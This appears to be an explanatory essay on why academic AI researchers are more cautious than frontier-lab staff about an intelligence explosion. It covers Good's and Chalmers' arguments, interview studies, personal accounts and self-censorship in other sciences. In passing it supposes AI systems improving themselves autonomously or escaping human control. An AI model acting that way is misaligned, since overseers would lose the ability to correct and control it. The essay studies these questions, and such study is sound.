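# Why academic AI researchers are cautious about discussing an intelligence explosion

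## The idea of an intelligence explosion and the claim about academic caution

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress. The proposed cause is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a more capable successor, which can then do the same faster. Researchers at the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often discuss this possibility. Academic AI researchers tend to be more sceptical, and some say that raising the subject can harm a career.

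A familiar explanation for the difference is sociological. The field has a history of broken promises, its review culture rewards criticism, and a researcher who talks about runaway machines risks sounding like a crank. This explanation may be right, but academics could also doubt the idea of an intelligence explosion because there are good reasons to doubt it. In that case their caution needs no special explanation, so it helps to begin with the argument itself.

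### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an article that most writers date to 1965 and some to 1966. He had already predicted such an "explosion" in a 1959 IBM research lecture. Pablo Stafforini's website reproduces the passage.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine would design better machines than people could. Those machines would be better designers still and could repeat the process, until human intelligence was left far behind. Good did not state this repetition, but Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it is implicit in the argument. Good concluded that people would never need to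 invent anything else, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under ...". Some quotations omit this condition, but Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) includes it.

The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument as numbered premises to show what an opponent has to deny. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) argues that human-level AI will arrive, that it will lead to AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and that this AI will lead to systems as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, so someone can accept the whole argument and still reject every forecast for the 2020s.

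The argument for an intelligence explosion depends mostly on an assumption that Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This could fail because intelligence has a ceiling, because more intelligent systems need not be better designers, or because returns diminish. Chalmers gives an example of diminishing returns in which a 10 per cent gain yields only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Although this process is recursive, the gains never compound to more than about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. The same recursive process with a steady 10 per cent gain would produce an explosion, with capability doubling roughly every seven generations.

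Chalmers argues that an intelligence explosion does not require a single thing called intelligence, in reply to the common objection that no such thing exists for a machine to increase. The argument needs only some capacity, such as programming ability, for which having more of it makes a system proportionately better at building systems that have it. The explosion would then extend to other abilities only to the extent that they increase with that capacity, which is a real restriction.

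### Three claims in one phrase

The phrase "intelligence explosion" combines three claims: that AI can help improve AI, that the improvements compound, and that they compound fast. People who disagree about an intelligence explosion are therefore often disagreeing about different claims.

Hardly anyone who follows the field now disputes that AI helps with AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. One of the main findings was that frontier companies already use their best models to build better ones. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But programming languages and spreadsheets also made researchers faster without raising fears of an intelligence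 explosion.

Compounding requires that each gain makes the next one larger or easier. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A compounding process would look like this early on, but a single large boost from good coding tools would also look like this for a year or so. However, METR saw no sign of bottlenecks that would stop further progress.

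Speed is a separate matter because it depends on how long each trip round the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. At the steady 10 per cent gain per generation in Chalmers' example, capability doubles in about fifteen years if a generation lasts two years, and in about seven months if it lasts a month.

Toner and colleagues describe several ways in which heavy automation could fall short of an explosion. The gains might shrink because each improvement takes more work than the last one saved. People might keep discovering new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. The parts of research that resist automation might also limit the overall speed. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, research would go ten times faster but would not accelerate further.

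People also define "recursive self-improvement" differently, which adds to the confusion. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, so it says this has not happened yet. Ord uses it for anything from humans doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains fizzle out. So a professor who says that recursive self-improvement is "not happening" may agree on all the facts with an engineer who says it is "already here".

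### What academics are supposed to be cautious about

Complaints that universities avoid the topic predate the current AI boom. In 2010 Chalmers observed that Good's article had been little appreciated, although Good was an eminent academic, and that discussion had moved to internet forums, popular books and workshops outside the universities. Chalmers guessed that academics were put off because the idea seemed speculative. The claim took its current form in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study of 25 interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger. They attribute academic scepticism to decades of unfulfilled promises and to critical peer review, and add that academics see the subject as professionally risky.

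"Caution" here can mean three things. A researcher may think an intelligence explosion is unlikely. They may think it fairly likely but tell colleagues that it is hype, or say nothing. Or they may think the question is worth studying but work on a safer topic. Self-censorship means withholding a view, or avoiding a topic one thinks worth studying, for fear of the consequences, so it doesn't include sceptics who say what they think.

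### Where a cost could fall

An academic career in AI depends more on conference papers than on journal articles or books. The main conferences are a few large annual meetings, chiefly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which reject most submissions. Several other researchers score each paper without officially knowing who wrote it, and the authors never learn who the reviewers were. A doctoral student needs a handful of accepted papers to compete for a research post, and more to compete for a professorship. Names matter a great deal in hiring, where a committee reads the candidate's publication list, asks senior people in the field for letters and invites the candidate to give a talk. Professors apply for grants to pay for students and computing time, and panels of other academics usually rank the applications.

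A paper about an intelligence explosion could fail in anonymous review without harming its author's reputation, though the author would still have lost most of a year. The reputational harm would occur in recommendation letters, hiring meetings and grant panels, where a lukewarm remark can be enough to rule out one of many good candidates. Tenured professors are safe from losing their jobs, but they still need grants and have students who will need jobs. If fear of these consequences explains the silence, doctoral students and postdocs should be the quietest.

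The history of AI could justifiably make researchers more skeptical of an intelligence explosion. Anyone who has watched several confident forecasts fail should give the next one less credit. Chalmers, who defends the argument for an intelligence explosion, agrees that many of the old predictions looked reasonable when people made them, so their failure should change our prior beliefs. History could also affect what researchers are willing to say. The field has been through AI winters, periods of reduced funding and interest that follow disappointed expectations, and a researcher who privately expects rapid progress might keep quiet to avoid helping to bring on another. Funders who remember past disappointments could also steer researchers away from the topic.

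Review culture most directly affects which topics researchers choose. Reviewers want results they can check, and a claim about how AI systems will change AI research over the coming decade is hard to test with experiments this year. Authors also learn to limit their published claims to what the evidence supports. Over many years, the habit of looking for faults may make researchers more skeptical in general. But a culture that applied criticism evenly would be as hard on confident dismissals of an intelligence explosion as on confident predictions of one. Review culture would favor dismissals only if reviewers held bold forecasts to a stricter standard than bold denials.

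The fear of looking like a crank first affects what academics say. They cannot check every claim, so they use where an idea is discussed as a rough guide to its quality, and for decades people discussed the intelligence explosion in science fiction and on internet forums. The effect on belief would be indirect. If people who take the argument seriously say nothing, their colleagues underestimate how many of them there are, and students hear only the weakest form of the argument.

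Any fear among researchers has not kept them from studying self-improving AI as a technical subject. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and reports that output in its core sample rose from single digits per quarter in early 2024 to about 500 in the second quarter of 2026. But nearly all of the 1,250 papers are about what the survey calls bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside test. Few address open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard of improvement. This pattern is equally consistent with researchers avoiding a risky topic and with researchers publishing on what they can currently build and measure.

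### Rival explanations

Academics may have weighed the argument and found it weak. There is plenty of published criticism. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists work that questions the growth assumptions, the feasibility of repeated self-improvement and the way advocates present the risks. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the objection that new ideas need testing on scarce and expensive hardware, so extra artificial researchers would end up waiting for machines. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the hypothesis an elegant possibility that sixty years of effort have never produced in practice. These papers show that academics can dismiss the idea in print, but not that the average machine-learning professor has considered it. Professors who have never thought about the question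 are neither rejecting the argument nor censoring themselves.

Researchers who expect an intelligence explosion may also leave academia. If 30 of the 100 university researchers in a field expect one, and 20 of those 30 take jobs at frontier companies, the share of believers among the remaining academics drops from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent, though nobody has changed their mind or hidden their views.

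Academics also have limited access to the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a November 2026 statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that outsiders struggle to judge the pace because most research happens inside frontier labs. METR's data included three internal models better than any the public had seen, according to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue for one jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that it "is missing too much". Academics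 who are not convinced by figures that only insiders can check are following an ordinary scientific rule.

The last rival explanation is that the companies, not the academics, distort the picture. Companies have a reason to exaggerate because they raise money on expectations. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion when it published its account of approaching self-improvement. The same announcement urged an industry-wide pause, which is an unusual way to attract investors, though a product that sounds dangerously powerful may also appeal to them. Exaggeration cannot be the full explanation, since Toner and colleagues say that private conversations confirmed the heavy use of AI inside the companies.

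These explanations can all be partly true, and the influence of culture is hardest to rule out where the evidence is least conclusive. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect fast progress and people who expect a plateau can each explain away contrary data. If AI cannot do a task, for example, those who expect a plateau see a lasting barrier, while those who expect fast progress see a problem that will soon be solved. When evidence can be read both ways, temperament, training and colleagues' opinions can influence which reading people accept.

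### What would count as evidence of silence

Interviews can provide direct evidence of the mechanism, because people can say what they held back, from whom and why, but they are poor at showing how common it is. Records of past funding decisions can establish whether broken promises led to cuts, and scored forecasts can establish whether doubt was accurate at the time, but neither shows what researchers think today. Experiments on peer review come closest to isolating a cause, because an experimenter can change only one feature of a manuscript and see whether the scores change.

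Comparing what researchers answer anonymously with what they say under their own names can show whether they are holding back. Suppose that academics put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 10 per cent both in an anonymous survey and in public, while company researchers say 50 per cent in both. The two groups disagree, but neither is hiding its view. Now suppose that both groups answer 30 per cent anonymously and that academics say 10 per cent in public. The groups hold the same belief, and the academics are holding back. A survey that finds academics more sceptical than company researchers could reflect either situation unless someone also measures what the same academics say publicly. Even then, the comparison would miss topic choice, because asking researchers for probabilities does not reveal what they would study if no job or grant depended on it.

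## What researchers say about professional risk: interviews and personal accounts

Most of the evidence that academics see the intelligence explosion as a risky subject comes from interviews that Severin Field and colleagues held in August and September 2025. Field did this work at the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, which trains AI safety researchers and funded the study. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and mostly covered other topics, such as how AI might take over AI research, whether companies would keep such systems to themselves and what governments should do. Only a few sentences in the published results are about careers, so it matters who said them.

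### Who agreed to talk

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to be interviewed, and 25 accepted. The team found seven by searching for papers on AI-assisted research and the intelligence explosion, and eight through workshops on subjects such as self-improving models at the 2024 NeurIPS and ICLR conferences. The other ten came through professional contacts and earlier interviewees, whom Field asked to suggest people who might disagree with them.

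Seven of the interviewees worked at frontier companies and four more had in the past. Nine were academics, but only three of those were professors. The others were a postdoctoral fellow and five doctoral students, one of them from a neighbouring science. The rest of the interviewees were two researchers at other large technology companies, a startup founder and two people from nonprofits.

This way of recruiting works well for collecting arguments but poorly for finding people who keep quiet. An academic who avoids the subject for fear of the consequences will probably not have written a paper or attended a workshop on it, and may well ignore a stranger's request to record an interview. But someone with a story of mistreatment might be glad to accept. Field and colleagues promised anonymity and let interviewees review their quotations, which may have reassured some of the more cautious academics.

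The interview guide has 14 core questions, including one about whether colleagues talk regularly about automated AI research and whether they are worried or excited. None is about whether the interviewee has ever held back a view or thinks the subject could harm a career, so the remarks about professional risk came up without a standard question. That makes each remark a little more believable, since Field did not suggest the idea, but nobody knows how many of the other interviewees would have agreed.

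Field alone read the transcripts and grouped the recurring themes, so no second reader checked the grouping. For the charts, Anthropic's model Claude categorized the transcripts one at a time, with the option of recording no clear position. The published counts do not always agree. In one passage, all but one of the interviewees accept that AI could come to improve itself without people, but in another, two dismiss the idea. In the abstract, 17 of 25 interviewees expect the most capable research systems to stay inside companies or governments, while in the results section the count is 10 of the 20 who addressed the question clearly, with six more taking a mixed view. These discrepancies are not serious for a study that set out to collect opinions, but they make differences of one or two people too small to rely on.

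### How common doubt was

Twenty of the 25 interviewees ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, so at least 11 did both. The two views are compatible, because AI could speed up AI research enough to be dangerous without the gains compounding. Field (2026) writes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay about the interviews for general readers, that the interviewees accepted that AI can improve AI development but disagreed about whether the process would be "recursive", meaning that the improvements would build on one another.

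At least seven of the 16 doubters must have worked outside academia, since only nine of the interviewees were academics. Only five interviewees left automated AI research out of the gravest risks, so at least four of the nine academics must have included it.

Academics leaned towards scepticism. They made up most of the interviewees who showed little concern about an intelligence explosion without dismissing the possibility. Company researchers mostly thought that steady improvement would lead to automated AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Of the 21 people who gave Field a clear view on this, 12 expected existing trends to be enough.

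Interviewees gave mostly technical reasons. A shortage of computing power came up in 11 interviews and a shortage of data in five. Fifteen people distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. A doctoral student at Stanford argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are very valuable, that experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which, and that a model trained on past work tends to learn what is typical. Someone can find this argument convincing without any pressure from colleagues. The same student still expected AI to make real contributions to AI research within a year or two.

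### The remarks about academic culture

The most often repeated remark came from a doctoral student, who told Field that an academic who raises these themes risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people in Silicon Valley discuss the same ideas freely. Doctoral students are among those with most to lose, and this student is the only academic quoted by Field and colleagues who describes a personal consequence. That consequence is ridicule, which is less serious than losing a job, and the published quotation does not show whether the student had experienced it, had seen it happen to someone else or was guessing.

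A professor described a more general pressure, saying that scepticism is part of academic culture and that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". This pressure would apply to any subject, and the remark supports the idea that academics gain standing by finding fault. The same professor also described how AI could search through design choices and improve its own performance, and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. The culture had evidently not changed this professor's mind, but it is unclear from the interview whether it had changed what the professor said to colleagues.

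The most serious claim was that academics could lose funding for discussing these questions. It came from a research scientist at a frontier company, who said that people there discuss them at work even if they don't believe in AGI, and that leadership encourages this. But in an academic setting, the scientist said, "you can't talk about this, or we'll, lose funding or something". The scientist may have experienced this before joining the company, heard it from friends, or assumed it, and "or something" suggests some uncertainty. None of the academics whom Field and colleagues quote mentions losing funding.

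Other remarks suggest a lack of interest rather than fear. The Stanford student thought most AI researchers don't even think about the problem. A company scientist found it ironic that academics seemed less aware of it than many politicians and members of the public.

Two interviewees, the postdoctoral fellow and the doctoral student from a neighbouring science, disliked the term "intelligence explosion". They may have disliked its reputation, or simply that it is very vague. A company scientist who defended the word "singularity" conceded that people mock it, so the mockery is not confined to universities.

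Field and colleagues support their conclusion about professional risk with the doctoral student's remark and give no count, although they count most other themes. Even if the nine academics had been a random sample, and Field had asked all nine whether the subject was risky for them and one had said yes, the true share among academics could have been anything from under 1 per cent to nearly half, at 95 per cent confidence. The real sample was not random and Field did not ask this question, so the interviews show that some academics perceive a risk, but not how many.

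### What else could explain the split

The interviewees had other explanations for the difference between companies and universities. Some pointed out that "deep believers" often leave academia for the companies. Some sceptics said that companies answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. A former company researcher attributed most of the difference to experience, because people inside the companies remember what the systems could do two and four years earlier, as well as the arguments that progress would stop, which turned out to be false.

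Field lists only these three explanations in the August 2026 essay, and career risk is not among them. The essay is short and was written to influence policy, so the omission need not mean that Field had changed his mind, but it suggests that he did not consider career risk a leading cause. He adds that the subject is gaining ground in universities, and mentions a workshop on recursive self-improvement at ICLR 2026.

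A professor from China who had raised the intelligence explosion on the social network Weibo said that people there thought it impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies concentrate on applications and making money. Interviewees with European experience, mainly of Germany and the United Kingdom, described similar scepticism, and one contrasted it with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". If that is right, opinion differs partly between Silicon Valley and everywhere else, and academic peer review cannot explain why Chinese companies are sceptical. Field and colleagues call this material speculative because it comes from a handful of people. The Chinese professor, though an academic, expects AI companies to remove people from the research process and says so on a public platform.

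### Two smaller interview studies

Two earlier sets of interviews dealt with automated AI research, and neither produced anything on professional risk. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and academic labs about their daily work and how much of it AI might take over in five years. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions, which they said could cover half or more of their work. Two expected only modest help, and one of the eight called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 per cent an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other four were in between. All eight agreed that programming and debugging would be automated first, but they disagreed about when this would happen and how much it would matter.

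The eight people have similar jobs but gave widely different answers, and a taboo isn't needed to explain the differences. The pessimists' limit now looks low. In the 2026 essay, Field writes that Anthropic's engineers were writing eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI tools, though Anthropic says this probably does not mean eight times the productivity.

For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025), Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson put a different question to five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They asked in March 2024 how much faster AI progress would be if 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replaced each worker at their company. The company would then have 900 times as much mental labour, but its computing power would grow only at the usual rate. The five guessed that progress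 would be between 2 and 20 times faster, and stressed how unsure they were.

The gap between 900 and 20 comes mostly from the limited computing power for experiments, and one researcher said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for machines. Others thought better planning, fewer bugs and more small experiments would get much more out of the same hardware. The interviewers knew their five subjects through professional networks and say the views probably represent researchers who expect fast progress. Even so, these company researchers raised the same objection about computing power that sceptics raise, so the objection alone is not evidence that an academic who makes it is influenced by academic culture.

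### Accounts by named researchers

Anonymous interviews leave out details that would help a reader judge the accounts. A few researchers have described their experiences under their own names, but they mostly write about the danger that advanced AI might escape human control or wipe out humanity. That subject is broader than the intelligence explosion and may provoke stronger reactions.

David Krueger, who co-wrote the interview study with two others, is now a professor at the University of Montreal. In *Diary of a Doomer* he recalls arriving there in 2013 for a master's degree in deep learning, already worried about human extinction. He kept his head down at first, partly to learn programming and partly because he wasn't sure how people would react. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger answered that it would eat the earth, and the others "looked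 at me like I was crazy". He had thought beforehand that the experts might have good reasons not to worry, might be looking forward to AI replacing people, or might not have thought about it. He found that most of them hadn't thought about it.

The argument became open after newspapers began covering the subject in response to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Krueger's supervisors, played down the danger on Canadian radio and sent the recording to the research group's mailing list. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread had 66 replies, 21 by Krueger and 11 by Bengio. Krueger writes that in those years almost everyone he talked to openly mocked him or called him crazy. He says that by about 2016 the mockery at conferences had mostly given way to a polite lack of interest: when he told strangers he was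 trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they said that was cool and went on to describe their own work.

Krueger's account is good evidence of ridicule, and his early caution is a small first-hand example of a student holding back. The account is poor evidence of harm to a career, because Krueger contradicted a famous supervisor 21 times on the group's mailing list and still became a professor in the same city. However, a student who gave up and left would be less likely to write a memoir about it. Krueger also supervised the interview study, so his account does not independently confirm it.

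Other academics remember the same atmosphere. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Krueger said that until quite recently most academics regarded work on aligning AI with human intentions as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared the feeling to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. But Saphra also called safety research a "super, super hot topic" that now attracts plenty of students. A fear that was reasonable for a student in 2013 may be out of date, and such a reputation can last after conditions change.

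Bengio later changed his mind, and his explanation of why it took so long has little to do with his career. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he describes reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of superhuman AI. He understood the arguments but carried on as before, "somehow looking the other way". At the time, he believed human-level AI was decades to centuries away. After seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4, he revised his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence, though he did not define human-level AI precisely. He writes that accepting the danger was painful because it meant questioning the value of his life's work, and that people who want to think well of themselves find comfort in reassuring arguments.

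A researcher in this position sincerely believes the reassuring argument, so he would give it in an anonymous survey as readily as on the radio, and comparing the two answers would reveal nothing. The mechanism could therefore be common without anyone censoring themselves. It is less helpful in explaining why academics differ from company researchers, who have at least as much self-respect invested in AI and much more money. It also influences views on whether AI is dangerous more than views on whether an intelligence explosion will happen, since a company researcher can protect his self-image by believing that the explosion would turn out well.

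Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 shows that company researchers can also feel constrained. Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, wrote that he left so that he could talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on Google, according to Inquirer Technology's *Google AI pioneer says he quit to speak freely about technology's 'dangers'* (2023). CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers* reported that he also said he did not want to criticise the company. The interviewees who praised the openness of frontier companies were describing conversations at work, whereas Hinton was concerned with speaking in public, where an employee's words can hurt the employer. Few people could leave as easily as Hinton, who was 75 and had worked at Google part-time.

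Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives the only direct report of worry about funding. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he mentions an earlier paper he co-wrote about people who might build harmful AI on purpose. Some senior researchers contacted the authors because they were concerned about how such a publication might affect the development and funding of AI research. Yampolskiy does not say who the researchers were, how many there were, or whether they asked for any changes.

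These researchers worried about grants across the field, rather than one author's grant. Yampolskiy lists the same concern among the standard objections to discussing AI risk, under the name "Keep it Quiet". The objection is that public talk of danger might lead to regulation, loss of funding for the field and another AI winter. A researcher could hold back for this reason out of loyalty to colleagues, without fearing for himself. In a longer list of objections that he leaves for later analysis, Yampolskiy includes the fear that important AI researchers might retaliate, but he names no one and cites no incident.

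Neither the interviewees nor the named writers identify an academic who lost a job, a grant or a promotion for discussing an intelligence explosion. Sanctions over other subjects are better documented. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* reports that hundreds of scholars have been sanctioned for expressing controversial ideas. It also cites a national survey of staff at US four-year colleges in which 4 to 11 per cent reported being disciplined, or threatened with discipline, over their teaching or research. Those controversies mostly concern claims that people consider harmful, whereas a hiring committee that merely finds a candidate eccentric can appoint someone else without a disciplinary hearing. The absence of cases is therefore evidence against open punishment, but much weaker evidence against quiet disfavour.

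### How other sciences have measured self-censorship

Researchers can change their behaviour even when nobody has been punished. The clearest demonstration is *The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008), a study of US health researchers after a political attack on their grants. In July 2003 a congressman proposed cancelling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Four of them were for studies of sexual behaviour. The proposal failed by two votes. That October a congressional staff member mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 scientists. Most of the grants were for research on sex, drug use and other behaviour related to HIV. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant, and nobody lost funding.

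Joanna Kempner interviewed 30 of the scientists two to three years later, then sent a survey to all 162 whose grants the critics had singled out. Of the 82 who replied, 51 per cent said they now removed words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" from the titles and summaries of their applications. One said that he or she now described studying "women at risk" rather than sex workers. Seven per cent redesigned studies to make them less sensitive, and 17 per cent dropped studies or did not renew them. Four respondents changed their careers. Two took research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country and one gave up academic research.

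Seventy-one per cent of respondents agreed that the controversy had produced a chilling effect, but only 34 per cent thought it had made them personally less likely to get NIH money. Kempner argues that they felt safe because they had learned to disguise their work. If so, it would be hard to find the damage afterwards by looking for rejected grants. Ten per cent said they felt pride at being on the list, and another 37 per cent felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Some of those who felt pride also censored themselves.

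Kempner found no clear difference by tenure or seniority. If the same held in AI, students would not be noticeably quieter than professors, although a simple fear of losing one's job should make them so. But all her subjects were already successful enough to lead a federal grant, so the study included no students, and the sample was too small to detect modest differences. She also warns that the scientists were recalling events from years before and that the study cannot prove cause and effect. Three people refused to take part because they feared the data might be subpoenaed, which suggests that the study missed the most frightened people.

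The comparison with AI is imperfect because Kempner's scientists had found their own names on a list in Congress, and AI academics have faced nothing like that over the intelligence explosion. But it still shows that a lack of punishments does not prove that researchers aren't censoring themselves.

A survey can measure self-censorship even when there has been no scandal. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* presented professors with ten controversial conclusions, for example about sex differences and racial bias. It measured separately how much they held back on each conclusion and how much they wanted to discourage other people's research on it. More conservative professors held back more on all ten, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.35. Researchers can use the two measures to compare the hostility that people fear with the hostility that their colleagues actually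 feel, which may differ.

In climate science, caution seems to have affected even the published predictions. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, compared forecasts by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science panel, with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer ice also shrank faster than the models had predicted, while temperatures stayed within the predicted range. The IPCC's first report overestimated warming and sea-level rise, but Brysse and colleagues found either no bias or underestimation in the three later reports.

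"Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?" argues that scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Outside pressure adds to this caution. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a large ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf. A spokesman said NASA would not put out another press release until it had a complete story. People make a similar point about AI, that one failed alarm makes the next harder to raise.

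Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists who had worked on these assessments. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested in 2009 that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the ones in the IPCC's report. This is one man's impression, but it describes a difference between what scientists believed privately and what they said publicly. The IPCC's 2007 report shows how such a difference can arise without anyone hiding anything. The IPCC had no reliable model of how fast the polar ice sheets might start to slide, so it left future changes in their movement out of its projected sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Omitting what it could not calculate was good scientific practice, but it lowered the total. Several scientists soon produced higher estimates on their own, up to two metres.

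The case for least drama has gaps. Brysse and colleagues rely on a few forecasts that others had already checked, and they accept that predictions might lag behind events solely because the physical system responds unevenly. To argue that political attacks don't explain everything, they point to the debate over what killed the dinosaurs. Many geologists resisted the idea of a meteorite impact partly because it seemed too dramatic, although no industry had a stake in the answer. But geologists had a long tradition of explaining things by gradual change, which computer science lacks. Computer scientists have lived through decades of doubling computing power.

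The AI case also differs in what counts as caution. In the 2023 essay, Bengio recalls a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10 per cent and thought the conservative response was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. They could have agreed on the number and still spoken quite differently in public. Similarly, an academic who gives an intelligence explosion a 10 per cent chance can truthfully tell a journalist that it is unlikely.

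### What a study of AI researchers would need

A study of this kind would first need a list of people to contact. Kempner had one and could write to everyone on it. The closest equivalent for AI is the list of authors at the main machine-learning conferences, from which a researcher could draw a random sample of doctoral students, professors and company staff. The sample should include people who have left universities, because a survey of current academics would miss anyone the atmosphere drove out. Estimating a share to within five percentage points takes about 385 replies from each group of interest. If only one in seven answered, as with Field's invitations, the researcher would have to write to about 2,700 academics.

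The questions would have to be about particular acts, because asking whether the subject is "risky" invites people to repeat what they have heard. It would be better to ask researchers whether, in the past three years, they had dropped a project on automated AI research, advised a student against one, or taken a phrase out of a grant application, and why. The reason matters because all academics adjust their plans to suit funders. Kempner counted a change as self-censorship only if the scientist blamed the controversy for it. By that standard, a professor who drops a project because it needs a thousand expensive chips is not self-censoring.

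Interviewers should also ask company researchers whether they hold back doubts about an intelligence explosion. An engineer who thinks the idea is nonsense might find it awkward to say so at a firm whose leaders believe in it, and nobody has asked how often that happens. If company and university researchers both withhold opinions that are unpopular where they work, the two groups will appear to disagree more than they do.

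The study would also need to include questions for reviewers and hiring committee members about what they would do with such an application, like the psychology survey's questions about discouraging research. Perhaps few would mind. Counting papers that contain the words "intelligence explosion" would be a poor substitute, because people who fear the phrase can do the same work under a blander name, as the health researchers did.

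Job and grant records could help settle whether publicly discussing an intelligence explosion actually harms researchers' careers. Someone could compare the jobs and grants that presenters at the 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement get over the next five years with those of researchers who had similar publications and presented at other workshops of the same conference.

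## Promises and funding cuts in AI, 1956 to 1993: the historical record

Funders cut AI budgets several times between 1966 and the early 1990s, for various reasons, some of which had little to do with broken promises. But the fear that alarming talk about AI could cause another AI winter is based on a familiar version of this history, in which researchers promised too much, funders lost patience and the whole field suffered.

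### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954 an IBM computer in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using a 250-word dictionary and six grammar rules. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the demonstration, warned that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he predicted that computers might well be translating important kinds of text within "five, perhaps three years", according to IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954). He guessed that scientific and technical writing might need as many as a hundred rules.

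The US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them. The committee concluded in *Language and Machines* (1966) that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text or was about to. After eight years of work, the Georgetown group still needed people to correct the computer's output, and this process took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. In one test, readers of uncorrected machine translations of physics documents were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. The government also had no shortage of translators. About 500 had registered for work at the US Employment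 Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

The committee still recommended funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science in its own right. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, suggested spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on it, more than the agencies had spent on machine translation in an average year.

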